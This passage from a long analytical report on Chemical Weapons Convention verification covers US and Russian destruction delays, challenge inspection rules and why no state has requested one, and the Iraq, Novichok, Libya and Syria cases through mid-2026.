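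Iran also objected that the decision left the time open-ended. The Council disagreed, because each state had to name a completion date. But the states chose those dates themselves, and the Conference set no consequence for missing them, so in practice the plan it accepted was a public promise that other governments could check but not enforce. Russia's last date was 2020. The American date was 30 September 2023, more than 11 years after the treaty's limit. Rozei describes it as the result of two five-year extensions, but the treaty allowed only one, which ended in 2012. The United States finished more than two months before the 2023 date.

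Few other governments shared Iran's suspicion. CBW Events, covering the treaty's third review conference in 2013, reported that most attributed the delays to technical and economic problems, not to reluctance to disarm. In a joint statement, however, China and the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement expressed "serious concern" that the deadline had passed (NAM CWC States Parties and China, 2013). Iran (2021) was still raising the matter nine years after the deadline, when the United States was the only possessor state with a declared stock left.

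### What the delay did to verification

The delay did not relax any of the inspectors' rules. The 2011 decision kept the Secretariat's checks in force until the last weapon was destroyed, and inspectors went on verifying inventories, shipments and destruction. In 2017, five years after the deadline, they verified the destruction of 1,936 tonnes in Russia, the United States and Libya. According to the OPCW (2018), the Secretariat met its aims at every inspection that year, and only one inspection related to chemical weapons raised an issue that needed further attention. This is the organisation's assessment of its own work, but it reported 23 such issues at industrial sites in the same year, so it was willing to record problems.

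In some ways, other governments had more information in the late years than in the early ones. They could compare the Director-General's reports, which drew on what inspectors had seen, with Russia's and the United States' own accounts. They could also send representatives to the plants. This made it easier to answer the Iranian claim that the United States meant to keep a stockpile. The remaining American weapons were almost all at two depots that inspectors visited, the quantities were known to the tonne, and the government was building plants to destroy them. This could not prove what American leaders intended, but it made a plan to keep the weapons seem unlikely.

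Delay made some checks harder. Stored weapons can be stolen or swapped until they are destroyed, and inspectors had to keep returning to recount them. Inspectors also had less to measure when munitions were old, as with the mustard shells at Blue Grass that went into the detonation chamber undrained. Waiting did not help, but earlier destruction might not have avoided this problem, because the shells were already decades old when the treaty took effect.

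The long programmes also took up OPCW staff time, because inspectors still at the American plants in 2023 were not available for industrial sites.

The larger damage was to the timetable's original purpose. Its steps were supposed to prevent a large gap from opening between the two stockpiles. At the start, Russia had about 1.4 times as much agent as the United States. By the end of 2011, it had nearly six times as much, with about 16,000 tonnes to the United States' 2,800 or so. After September 2017 the imbalance reversed, and for almost six years the United States had a declared stock while Russia had none.

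Neither state used the other's lateness as a reason to stop. The United States destroyed most of its weapons while Russia was far behind, and also paid for part of the Russian programme. Thränert and Tucker's likely explanation is that by the early 1990s both countries had lost interest in large chemical arsenals, which mattered much less to them than nuclear weapons. A state that still relied on its chemical weapons might have reacted differently to a rival that had fallen ten years behind, so the Convention's two largest disarmament programmes did not test the principle of levelling out under those conditions.

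## Looking for weapons that were never declared

The destruction programmes in Russia and the United States dealt with weapons that the two governments had listed themselves. If a government suspects that another member has left weapons off its list, Article IX of the Convention lets it question that state, have the Executive Council do so, or demand an inspection of a particular place.

### From questions to a challenge inspection

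A government that doubts another state's compliance should, "whenever possible", raise the matter directly with that state first. The other state has 10 days to reply with enough information to settle it. The two can also agree on an inspection between themselves, without the OPCW. The government can also ask through the Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours and sets the same 10-day limit. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the available data. After 60 days without a resolution, the government can request a special session of the Conference.

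These steps depend largely on what the suspected state chooses to say, and a state with a hidden depot can answer every question on time and still lie.

Any member may request a challenge inspection at "any facility or location" on another member's territory or under its control, whether or not that member has declared the site. The inspected state must let the inspectors in. The requesting government must supply the information behind its suspicion and may not make unfounded requests.

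The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41 votes, and neither government in the dispute may vote. Unlike in most Council decisions, an abstention therefore helps the government that wants action.

For a site the state has never declared, the slowest timetable the rules allow is this:

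| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors land | State receives the request and the location |
| 12 hours after landing | State starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | State accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | Inspectors reach the perimeter and take over monitoring of the exits |
| 108 hours | State gives access inside the perimeter |
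| 84 hours after access begins | Inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

A state can keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days after it receives an inspection request. It may have up to 24 hours to empty them before anyone starts recording the vehicles that leave. After that, inspectors may examine departing lorries, but not people or their private cars. A day is not long to clear a depot of several thousand shells, and satellites might see the convoy, but a few grams of nerve agent would fit in a coat pocket.

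While the two sides argue about the perimeter, inspectors may take air, soil and waste water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around it. A state that used the delay to wash down a laboratory could leave evidence in the drains.

Inside the site, the inspectors work under rules called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a shroud. The inspectors' report, which goes to every member, must assess how much access they received, so it will record if a state covered too much.

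The British government tried the idea on its own sites before the treaty was finished. The government's practice inspections tested whether it could demonstrate compliance at sensitive sites and still protect its secrets, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

### Why no government has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had requested the related procedure for investigating an alleged attack either. Governments have instead asked for missions arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In a November 2026 statement, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible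 for using chemicals in Ukraine, but did not ask for a challenge inspection.

Governments often accuse each other of violating the Convention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of an inspection has been enough to keep states honest. The United States has accused Iran of violations for more than two decades, and *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from the Washington policy institute FDD, reports that several Western allies and Israel share the US assessment. Deterrence cannot explain why a government that believes another is cheating does not ask for an inspection.

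The treaty's wording may discourage states from requesting challenge inspections. Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) notes that a state can request one at any stage of a dispute, but that the Convention encourages states to treat it as a last resort. The longer states go without requesting one, the more serious an accusation the first request becomes. Partly for this reason, the Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent by requesting one.

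A government may also fear that the inspectors would find nothing. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that a state has hidden weapons, and an inspection would find them three times in ten if they existed. After a clean inspection, it should still be about 86 per cent sure:

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

A challenge inspection that found no weapons would barely change the view of the state that requested it, but the accused state could cite the OPCW report in its defense. This risk is greatest when the suspected quantity is small. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW expert, told RFE/RL that it was "an open question" whether a challenge inspection could reveal small-scale production in Russia.

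A government that requests an inspection may also have to reveal how it knows about the building, which could endanger an informant. It may also expect a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own laboratories. Protecting intelligence was already a concern at an expert workshop summarised by the Office of Justice Programs, an American government agency. At the workshop, 28 specialists from eight countries worked through a hypothetical inspection.

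The Council's voting rules are a less convincing explanation. In April 2018, Russia asked the Council to set up a joint inquiry into the Salisbury poisoning and lost by 15 votes to 6, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Russia would have needed 31 votes to block a British request for an inspection. The newspaper also cited a report in The Times that British security services believed they had located the Russian laboratory that made the agent. If that was true, Britain could have named a site and had little reason to fear a veto, so it was more likely worried that inspectors would find nothing or that the request would expose an intelligence source.

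Inspectors also face practical obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 51 states had not designated an airport or other entry point for them, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously slow a mission, but it has repeatedly sent teams abroad despite them.

Governments can also act outside the Convention. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the alternative, a challenge inspection, as "uncharted territory".

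### Iraq's secret destruction

The most thorough search for undeclared chemical weapons took place in Iraq, outside the Convention, which was still being negotiated when the search began. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required it to disclose its chemical, biological and missile programmes and destroy them under supervision. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect them, and replaced it with UNMOVIC in 1999.

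These inspectors had far wider powers than the OPCW's. They could visit declared and undeclared sites without notice, move freely, interview people, copy records and take samples out of the country, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). They used aerial photography, ground-penetrating radar and computer forensics, and they monitored Iraq's imports. A victorious coalition had imposed these terms on Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says the authority "to go anywhere at anytime" is unlikely to serve as a model for future inspections.

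According to the UN (1999), Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial prohibited weapons. That summer it destroyed large quantities of what it had concealed, with no inspectors present, and it did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. According to a table published by the Australian Parliament, Iraq declared that it had 127,941 filled and unfilled chemical munitions in January 1991, and it said it had destroyed about 29,660 of these itself, nearly a quarter.

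If that was true, Iraq had done what the Security Council wanted but had also destroyed the best evidence that it had done so. Inspectors had to reconstruct what happened from buried remains, documents and people's memories.

Steel survives an explosion, so inspectors could dig up and count recognisable bomb parts. In February 2003, Iraq invited UNMOVIC to watch the excavation of R-400 aerial bombs, a type it had built in separate versions for chemical and biological agents. According to UNMOVIC (2004), the diggers recovered eight intact bombs and parts of 96 more. Liquid from two of the intact bombs contained fragments of anthrax DNA and traces of the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. This supported Iraq's account that it had neutralised the agent before destroying the bombs.

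A fragment can show that a bomb existed and that somebody broke it up, but it cannot easily show when this happened or how much agent the bomb had held. UNSCOM found that Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces at some destruction sites, so inspectors could not assume that Iraq had destroyed a weapon where they found its parts.

A government that controls its archives can produce a document to fit its story, so records are most useful when inspectors can check them against evidence the government did not prepare for them. Iraq presented a document to support its claim that 15 special missile warheads arrived at a site called Nibai late on 8 July 1991 and that it destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM listed this among Iraq's misrepresentations, although it found other Iraqi accounts correct.

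One such record concerned weapons that Iraq had used. Inspectors estimate what a state should have left by subtraction:

weapons left = made + imported − used − destroyed

A state can hide weapons by overstating how many it has used, lost or destroyed. Iraq said that its air force had dropped 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1998 UNSCOM inspectors found an air force document that put the number at 13,000, but Iraqi officials took it from them and did not hand it over until late 2002. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Inspectors could not tell from the document whether those bombs still existed or Iraqi clerks had kept poor records during the war.

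Defectors can tell inspectors where to look, but they may want money, asylum or the fall of their government, and inspectors still need to find something at the places they name. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq responded by leading inspectors to boxes of documents on his farm and blaming him for the concealment. Kamel told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. Later evidence supported this, but nobody could confirm it at the time, and the new documents showed how much Iraq had lied about. Another defector, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that he had made up, and the United States repeated his claims before the 2003 invasion.

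When UNSCOM left Iraq in 1998, it still could not account for about 550 mustard-filled munitions and some 16,000 unfilled ones. The filled ones were less than half of one per cent of the stock Iraq declared for 1991. A review by the Commonwealth Institute, an American research group, suggests that the inspectors' methods may not have been able to resolve some of these doubts, and that other confidence-building measures were needed.

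"Unaccounted for" means inspectors could not establish what had happened to a weapon. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders often took it to mean that Iraq still had the weapon. Iraq's long record of deception made that inference understandable, but the records would have the same gap if Iraq had blown up the weapons and kept no list.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons while an army controlled the country and former officials were in custody. *The Iraq weapons report*, by a weapons specialist writing in openDemocracy, noted that the group's 2003 interim report described no chemical weapons. Supporters of the war pointed instead to the interim report's evidence that Saddam remained committed to making them. In its final report in 2004, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found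 no credible sign that production had resumed. It had found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions.

That judgement still stands on whether Iraq had an active arsenal, but it was less reliable as a count of the weapons that remained. American troops went on finding old chemical shells and bombs for years, and in 2014 The New York Times put the total reported between 2004 and 2011 at roughly 5,000. Most dated from before 1991, and many had corroded. So even an occupying power, with unlimited access and the defeated government's officials to question, could reach a sound conclusion about the programme without finding everything it had left behind.

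### Novichok and Russia's declaration

Nobody has had comparable access in Russia. On 4 March 2018, five months after the OPCW presented its certificate for the Russian stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Novichok nerve agent and that Russia was responsible. That summer, Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle poisoned two people in a nearby town and killed one of them, Dawn Sturgess.

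The published British case is strongest on who carried out the attack. According to SIPRI, about 250 detectives reviewed thousands of hours of security camera footage and took more than 1,400 statements. Prosecutors charged two Russians who had travelled under the names Petrov and Boshirov, and Britain identified them as intelligence officers. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* recounts that Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. The United States formally determined in August 2018 that Russia had used a chemical weapon, and in later compliance reports it has assessed that Russia retains an undeclared chemical weapons programme.

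Russia denies involvement in the poisoning. Its foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, said that Britain and the United States had concocted the case, according to Synergia Foundation's *UK spy poisoning*, an Indian think tank's commentary written before the charges. The commentary objected that Britain had not yet cited credible sources. Russian officials argued that other countries could have made the agent and complained that May had demanded an explanation within about a day, although Article IX allows 10 days. Britain rejected Russia's proposal for a joint inquiry because it would have made the suspect one of the investigators.

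By 2018, other governments knew about Novichoks, and a competent laboratory could make a small amount for research on protection, so identifying the poison does not establish who made it. But the British attribution also rests on the two suspects' travel and movements, on intelligence, and on Russia's motive to kill Skripal. The idea that another country supplied the agent explains none of these.

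At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team to collect its own samples. Independent laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical and noted that it was very pure. The OPCW did not say who had made it or where, which was not part of the team's task. The purity probably did not help investigators, because impurities might tie a sample to a particular method or laboratory. The OPCW has not inspected any site in Russia in connection with the case.

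If Britain had requested a challenge inspection in 2018, Russia could have used the managed access rules to restrict chemical analysis to chemicals listed in the Schedules. Novichoks were not listed until June 2020, so on a literal reading of the rules, inspectors might have sampled the right place and been unable to report the agent they found. Adding Novichoks to the Schedules removed that difficulty, but UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether it solved the underlying problems of compliance and accountability or only masked them for a time.

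The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020, and laboratories, including ones working for the OPCW, found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok-type agent. Russia invited OPCW inspectors, but the visit did not take place because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries questioned Russia under the clarification procedure in Article IX. Russia replied within the 10 days allowed, partly with questions of its own, but the 45 countries did not regard this as an answer, and the procedure produced no new facts.

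The argument has since moved to whether the OPCW may assign blame at all. In March 2026, Russia's envoy said that attributing responsibility "goes beyond the OPCW's mandate", according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*. He was referring to a team that investigates attacks in Syria. Britain still maintains that Russia "has repeatedly used Novichok agents", in the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

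The public evidence does not settle whether the agent came from a store that Russia never declared or from a later batch. The earliest evidence about Novichoks came from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet programme, who revealed in the Russian press in 1992 that it had developed a new class of nerve agent. The authorities jailed him for a time, and he later emigrated to the United States and published the chemical structures. His testimony supports the claim that Soviet chemists made these agents, but it cannot establish whether any remained when Russia drew up its declaration, because he had left the programme several years earlier. Production records or interviews with former colleagues might establish that, but the Russian government controls access to both.

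### Libya's new government opens the depots

In Libya, that control passed to a new government. Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its chemical weapons in 2003, joined the Convention the next year and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard, along with precursors and unfilled bombs. Western governments presented Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament. OPCW inspectors verified the stock and watched Libya destroy about half of the mustard before the plant broke down in February 2011.

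Gaddafi fell from power later that year. In November 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons the old declaration had left out, and inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. It included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Libya added them to its declaration and later destroyed them under inspection.

The undeclared quantity was small next to the declared stock, but the case shows that cooperation over declared weapons is weak evidence that a declaration is complete. Gaddafi's government had publicly given up its programme, accepted foreign help and let inspectors in for seven years, and it had still kept some weapons back.

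A new government can reveal more than inspectors partly because it has different incentives. It can blame its predecessor for the lie, and the Convention lets it correct the declaration without penalty. It also has the guards, drivers and storekeepers who know which bunkers to search. Its information can expose other states too. The United States says that Iran supplied chemical munitions to Libya in the 1980s and failed to declare the transfer, which the Convention requires for large shipments. Iran rejects the accusation. For years, there was no Libyan record to compare with Iran's declaration.

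But other governments cannot choose when a revolution happens, and one may scatter the weapons, records and staff before anybody asks for them. Iraq's archives were looted in 2003. Insiders may still come forward, as in Syria, where chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government gave information about undeclared items in August 2025. The OPCW's inspectors visited the location after the new authorities had made it safe enough to reach (OPCW (2026)).

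## Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention during a civil war and under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. Kimball (2026) reports more than 1,400 deaths in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, while an AFP report in the Hindustan Times cites American intelligence that more than 1,000 people died. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian targets, but agreed with Russia, Assad's ally, on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

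The chemicals that Syria went on to declare were all gone by January 2016. Inspectors are still looking for what it left out.

### The declared stock

Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September 2013, after the treaty's ordinary destruction deadlines had passed. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) explains that the Executive Council sets the order of destruction and the verification procedures for states that join this late. The Executive Council did so on 27 September, and the UN Security Council endorsed its decision the same day in resolution 2118. Syria had until mid-2014 to eliminate all its chemical weapons, whereas Russia took 20 years and the United States 26.

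Trapp (2015) reviewed the operation for the OPCW in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* and found that the organisation began with incomplete or uncertain information about what it had to remove, and that sixteen years of routine inspections had left it with habits unsuited to a war zone. All the staff who went to Syria were volunteers. Part of the first team, which arrived at the start of October 2013, helped Syrian officials with the form of their declaration, but the government decided what to put in it.

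The government declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, an article on al-bab, a website about Middle Eastern politics. Inspectors reached 21 of the sites within a month. Fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit, and Syrian personnel filmed one of them, near Aleppo, with sealed cameras that recorded the time and position of each image. The inspectors could authenticate the footage but could not choose on the spot where to point the camera.

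The Convention would normally have barred Syria from sending its chemicals abroad, but the country had no destruction plant and could not build one during the war. Resolution 2118 therefore authorised other states to take the chemicals out of Syria and destroy them. In November 2013, after street protests, Albania refused an American request to host the work, so the United States installed two transportable neutralisation units on a cargo ship, the Cape Ray.

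Lorries took the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships loaded them under naval escort. The last load left Syria in late June 2014. At a port in Italy, dockworkers moved the most dangerous chemicals from the Danish ship to the Cape Ray. Trapp records who destroyed the rest:

| Place | What went there |
|---|---|
| Syria | Isopropanol and unfilled munitions |
| Cape Ray, at sea | Mustard, and DF, the main ingredient of sarin |
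| Munster, Germany | Liquid left after the ship neutralised the mustard |
| Two commercial plants in Britain | Other chemicals, including two ingredients for binary weapons |
| Commercial plants in Texas and Finland | Remaining chemicals and liquid waste |

Published totals for the stock differ slightly. The OPCW's first public summary, in autumn 2013, gave about 1,290 tonnes, with 1,000 in Category 1 and 290 in Category 2. Kimball gives 1,308 tonnes for the whole operation, which most accounts round to 1,300. Rounding in the first summary probably explains the gap. Kimball calls the 1,308 tonnes "chemical agents", but only the mustard, about 20 tonnes, was finished agent, and nearly all the rest was ingredients. The total also appears to include roughly 120 tonnes of isopropanol that Syria destroyed on its own territory instead of shipping out.

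The Cape Ray handled a little under half of the stock. American officials reported that it neutralised 581 tonnes of DF and just under 20 tonnes of mustard between 7 July and 18 August 2014. That is about 600 tonnes in 42 days:

600 ÷ 42 ≈ 14 tonnes a day

This rate is within the range that Clapham and Tang estimate for such units, and about 17 times the average rate at Pueblo. The chemicals on the ship were in bulk containers, so nobody had to open any shells.

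The DF mattered more than its weight suggests. It turns into sarin when somebody mixes it with isopropanol, a common solvent. A molecule of DF has a mass of about 100 units and a molecule of sarin about 140, so if all the DF had reacted, it would have made:

581 × 140/100 ≈ 810 tonnes of sarin

Turning Syria's DF into sarin would have taken about 350 tonnes of isopropanol, nearly three times what Syria declared. Destroying the declared isopropanol did little to stop Syria making sarin again, because a state can buy more on the open market. Destroying the DF removed an ingredient that is hard to make and has almost no other use. A planning group of OPCW and government experts had recommended setting the order of destruction by how much each item threatened the aims of the Convention.

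The Cape Ray finished its work about seven weeks after the mid-2014 target, and a plant in Texas destroyed the last of the declared chemicals, cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, in early January 2016. By September 2015 governments had paid just over 50 million euros into the OPCW's fund for destroying the Syrian stock, according to Trapp. That comes to less than 40,000 euros a tonne, compared with more than a million dollars a tonne in the American programme, but it excludes the cost of the Cape Ray, the escorts and much else that states contributed in kind.

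The OPCW also had to verify that the factories were destroyed. Its monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), records that the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and all the declared chemicals removed in 2014. The destruction of these facilities and chemicals is not seriously disputed.

### The Declaration Assessment Team

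In April 2014, while chemicals were still leaving through Latakia, the OPCW sent a few experts to Damascus to tidy up the data in Syria's declaration. They became a standing group, the Declaration Assessment Team, and had made twelve visits by November 2015. The team visited sites, took samples for outside laboratories, held technical meetings with officials and interviewed leading figures in the weapons programme.

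This work is valuable because it lets inspectors compare a government's account with other evidence. Suppose a government states that a workshop never handled nerve agent. Inspectors take scrapings from its drains, and two laboratories independently report a compound that forms when sarin breaks down. The government then has to explain the compound. If it says that a contaminated tank came from another plant, the inspectors can ask for the transport record and question engineers from both plants separately about when the tank moved. A true account should hold up under these checks, while a false one has to match chemical evidence that the officials did not control and the recollections of engineers who may not have had time to agree on a story.

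Syria's answers often changed. According to al-bab, OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü complained in 2016 that many of them were "not scientifically or technically plausible" and that new information sometimes contradicted Syria's earlier statements. The former government acknowledged that its first declaration was incomplete. Some omissions may have been honest mistakes, since officials drew up the list within weeks, during a war.

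The Secretariat reported each unresolved question to the Council as an "outstanding issue". The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist* describes several that were still open in December 2023:

- Syria had not fully declared what went on at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state body that ran much of the weapons work.
- Syria said that it had never used one production plant to make chemical weapons, but the Secretariat wanted it to declare how much nerve agent the plant had produced.
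- Inspectors had detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the research centre's Barzah site, and Syria had not given a sufficient technical explanation.
- Inspectors had also seen boxes of a dual-use chemical, one with both civilian and military uses, stored in large quantities at Barzah.

None of these proves that Syria had hidden weapons, and a Schedule 2 chemical can have an innocent origin. After Iraq, the OPCW had good reason to be careful about treating an unexplained item as an existing one. It avoided that mistake by reporting, year after year, that the declaration "cannot be considered accurate and complete". In doing so, it declined to confirm the declaration and left Syria to supply the missing explanation.

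Between 2014 and May 2026, the Secretariat opened 26 issues and closed 7 of them. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or that inspectors had never been able to verify. Al-bab also reports 19 open issues in 2020, but they may not be the same 19, because the Secretariat raised new issues as well as closing old ones.

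In December 2023, the Assad government's representative told the Security Council that Syria had fulfilled all its obligations, destroyed its entire stockpile and ended its programme, and that Western governments were using the OPCW as a platform against states that did not follow them. Russia agreed that Damascus had "fully fulfilled" resolution 2118 and called the OPCW politicised. Brazil, which did not take Syria's side, warned of a "crisis of credibility" at the OPCW after contested votes.

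Syria and Russia were right about the declared stock, but they treated that as an answer to whether Syria had undeclared weapons. Their argument would have been stronger if Syria had let the assessment team work. Instead, the team went more than two and a half years without a round of consultations before October 2023, largely because Syria had refused a visa to one of the team's experts.

### Sarin after the declared stock was gone

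Attacks provided the best evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. On 4 April 2017, more than a year after the last declared chemicals were destroyed, sarin killed more than 80 people in the northern town of Khan Shaykhun. In October 2017, a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

Part of the investigators' case rested on the OPCW's samples of DF, a sarin precursor that Syria had declared in 2013. Sarin carries impurities from its ingredients and the process used to make it. The investigators compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with the DF samples and concluded that its maker had most likely used DF from the Syrian stockpile. Sampling the declared stock before its destruction had given them a reference for recognising undeclared weapons. Another maker could in principle have produced the same impurities, but only by knowing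 the Syrian recipe and copying it closely.

Russia vetoed an extension of the joint team's mandate in November 2017. The Conference responded in June 2018 by creating the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper.

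Chlorine is an ordinary industrial product, so a state that drops a cylinder of it from a helicopter breaks the ban on use without necessarily having left a stockpile off its declaration. Sarin has no such everyday supply, so its use meant that Syria had either kept some back in 2013 or made more afterwards, as al-bab notes. Making more would have required ingredients and a workshop that Syria had not declared.

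On 9 July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where the weapons used at Ltamenah had been developed, made and stored, to declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and to resolve every outstanding issue in its initial declaration. Syria had done none of these by the deadline.

The Conference suspended some of Syria's rights on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 85 per cent voted in favour, well above the required two thirds. Russia, China and Iran were among the 15 against. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold any office. It remained a member and kept all its obligations.

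This was a mild penalty for using nerve agent, and it had little effect on the Syrian government. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and force, but imposing them required another resolution that Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China had blocked sanctions over earlier chemical attacks.

### Access after December 2024

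Assad fled on 8 December 2024. In a statement to the Council in July 2025, Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, described the previous eleven years as "obstruction by the former regime". He noted that the new government had inherited both the weapons programme and Syria's commitments under the Convention.

The new authorities let inspectors in from March 2025. By January 2026, Syria counted eight deployments to 23 sites, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The Secretariat took over the assessment team's work through a new Office of Special Missions and soon had far more places to look. Syria had declared 26 locations by then, three more than in 2013, and the OPCW had information that over 100 others might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

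A suspected location may contain no weapons, because it was an office, a training ground or a store that soldiers emptied years ago. In January 2026, the UN reported that at least two of the places visited might qualify as sites that Syria should have declared, and by May the OPCW had raised this to four. Four out of a little over 20 visited is a fairly high rate, but inspectors tended to go first where their information was best, so the remaining locations are unlikely to include another 15 or 20.

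Samples supported what former programme staff had told the inspectors. In August 2025, a team sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. The team returned in January 2026 and took four more samples, in which the laboratories found a second agent. Separately, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that samples from one site contained evidence of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* (September 2025).

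In January 2026, the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents. In March they handed over three more boxes with over 7,500 pages, which the inspectors scanned and returned. Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages by June, and Arab News reported by October that it had passed 100,000 documents. Syria's foreign minister said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed other records. The Secretariat still has to translate and analyse most of the documents, but it can now check one archive against another, as UNSCOM did with the Iraqi air force's figures for bombs dropped.

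Before a visit to the Aleppo area in late January 2026, Syria told the OPCW Secretariat about a location holding 75 undeclared cylinders, whose contents are not public. The cylinders then disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation, and as of May the OPCW was still waiting for its findings. The inventory, seals and freeze that protect a declared stock did not cover the cylinders.

### The find of May 2026

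Inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran on 28 February, and returned in April. In early May, a team visited several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found aerial bombs and rockets, the largest discovery since Assad's fall, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

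The OPCW wrote of "dozens" of munitions. According to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026), Syria reported 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it. Syrian authorities also announced that they were holding 18 people, including senior officers and former experts from the research centre.

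According to Syria, the bombs resembled those used at Ltamenah in 2017, and the other munitions resembled those used at Ghouta in 2013. Nakamitsu confirmed the match with Ghouta for the rockets when she briefed the Security Council on 4 June, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Assad's government had maintained for more than a decade that rebels fired the Ghouta rockets. A rocket of the same type in a government store does not show who fired those at Ghouta, but it is hard to reconcile with that account. It also shows that Syria's declaration omitted the kind of munition whose use had led to the declaration.

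Russia told the Security Council that those celebrating should "cool their ardour" and that any findings needed careful, depoliticised verification. The new Syrian government has a motive to incriminate its predecessor, and it controlled the sites before the inspectors came. But to plant the munitions, it would have had to produce or obtain dozens that matched remains investigators had recorded years earlier, and place them with a large archive that OPCW experts were about to read. Russia had already dismissed talk of new samples and documents in January as "detached from reality", without waiting for the evidence.

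France's representative thought that the find was "only just beginning to reveal" how much Syria had concealed.

### Declaring and destroying what inspectors found

Syria submitted an amendment covering the new finds in June 2026. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* quotes Nakamitsu's account, which lists one more production facility, a newly discovered chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. She said Syria was keeping the newly found items in the storage facilities, but the foreign minister listed those facilities among the things that Assad's government had concealed. If she is right, the storage facilities are new, and the amendment exposed one hidden facility instead of three.

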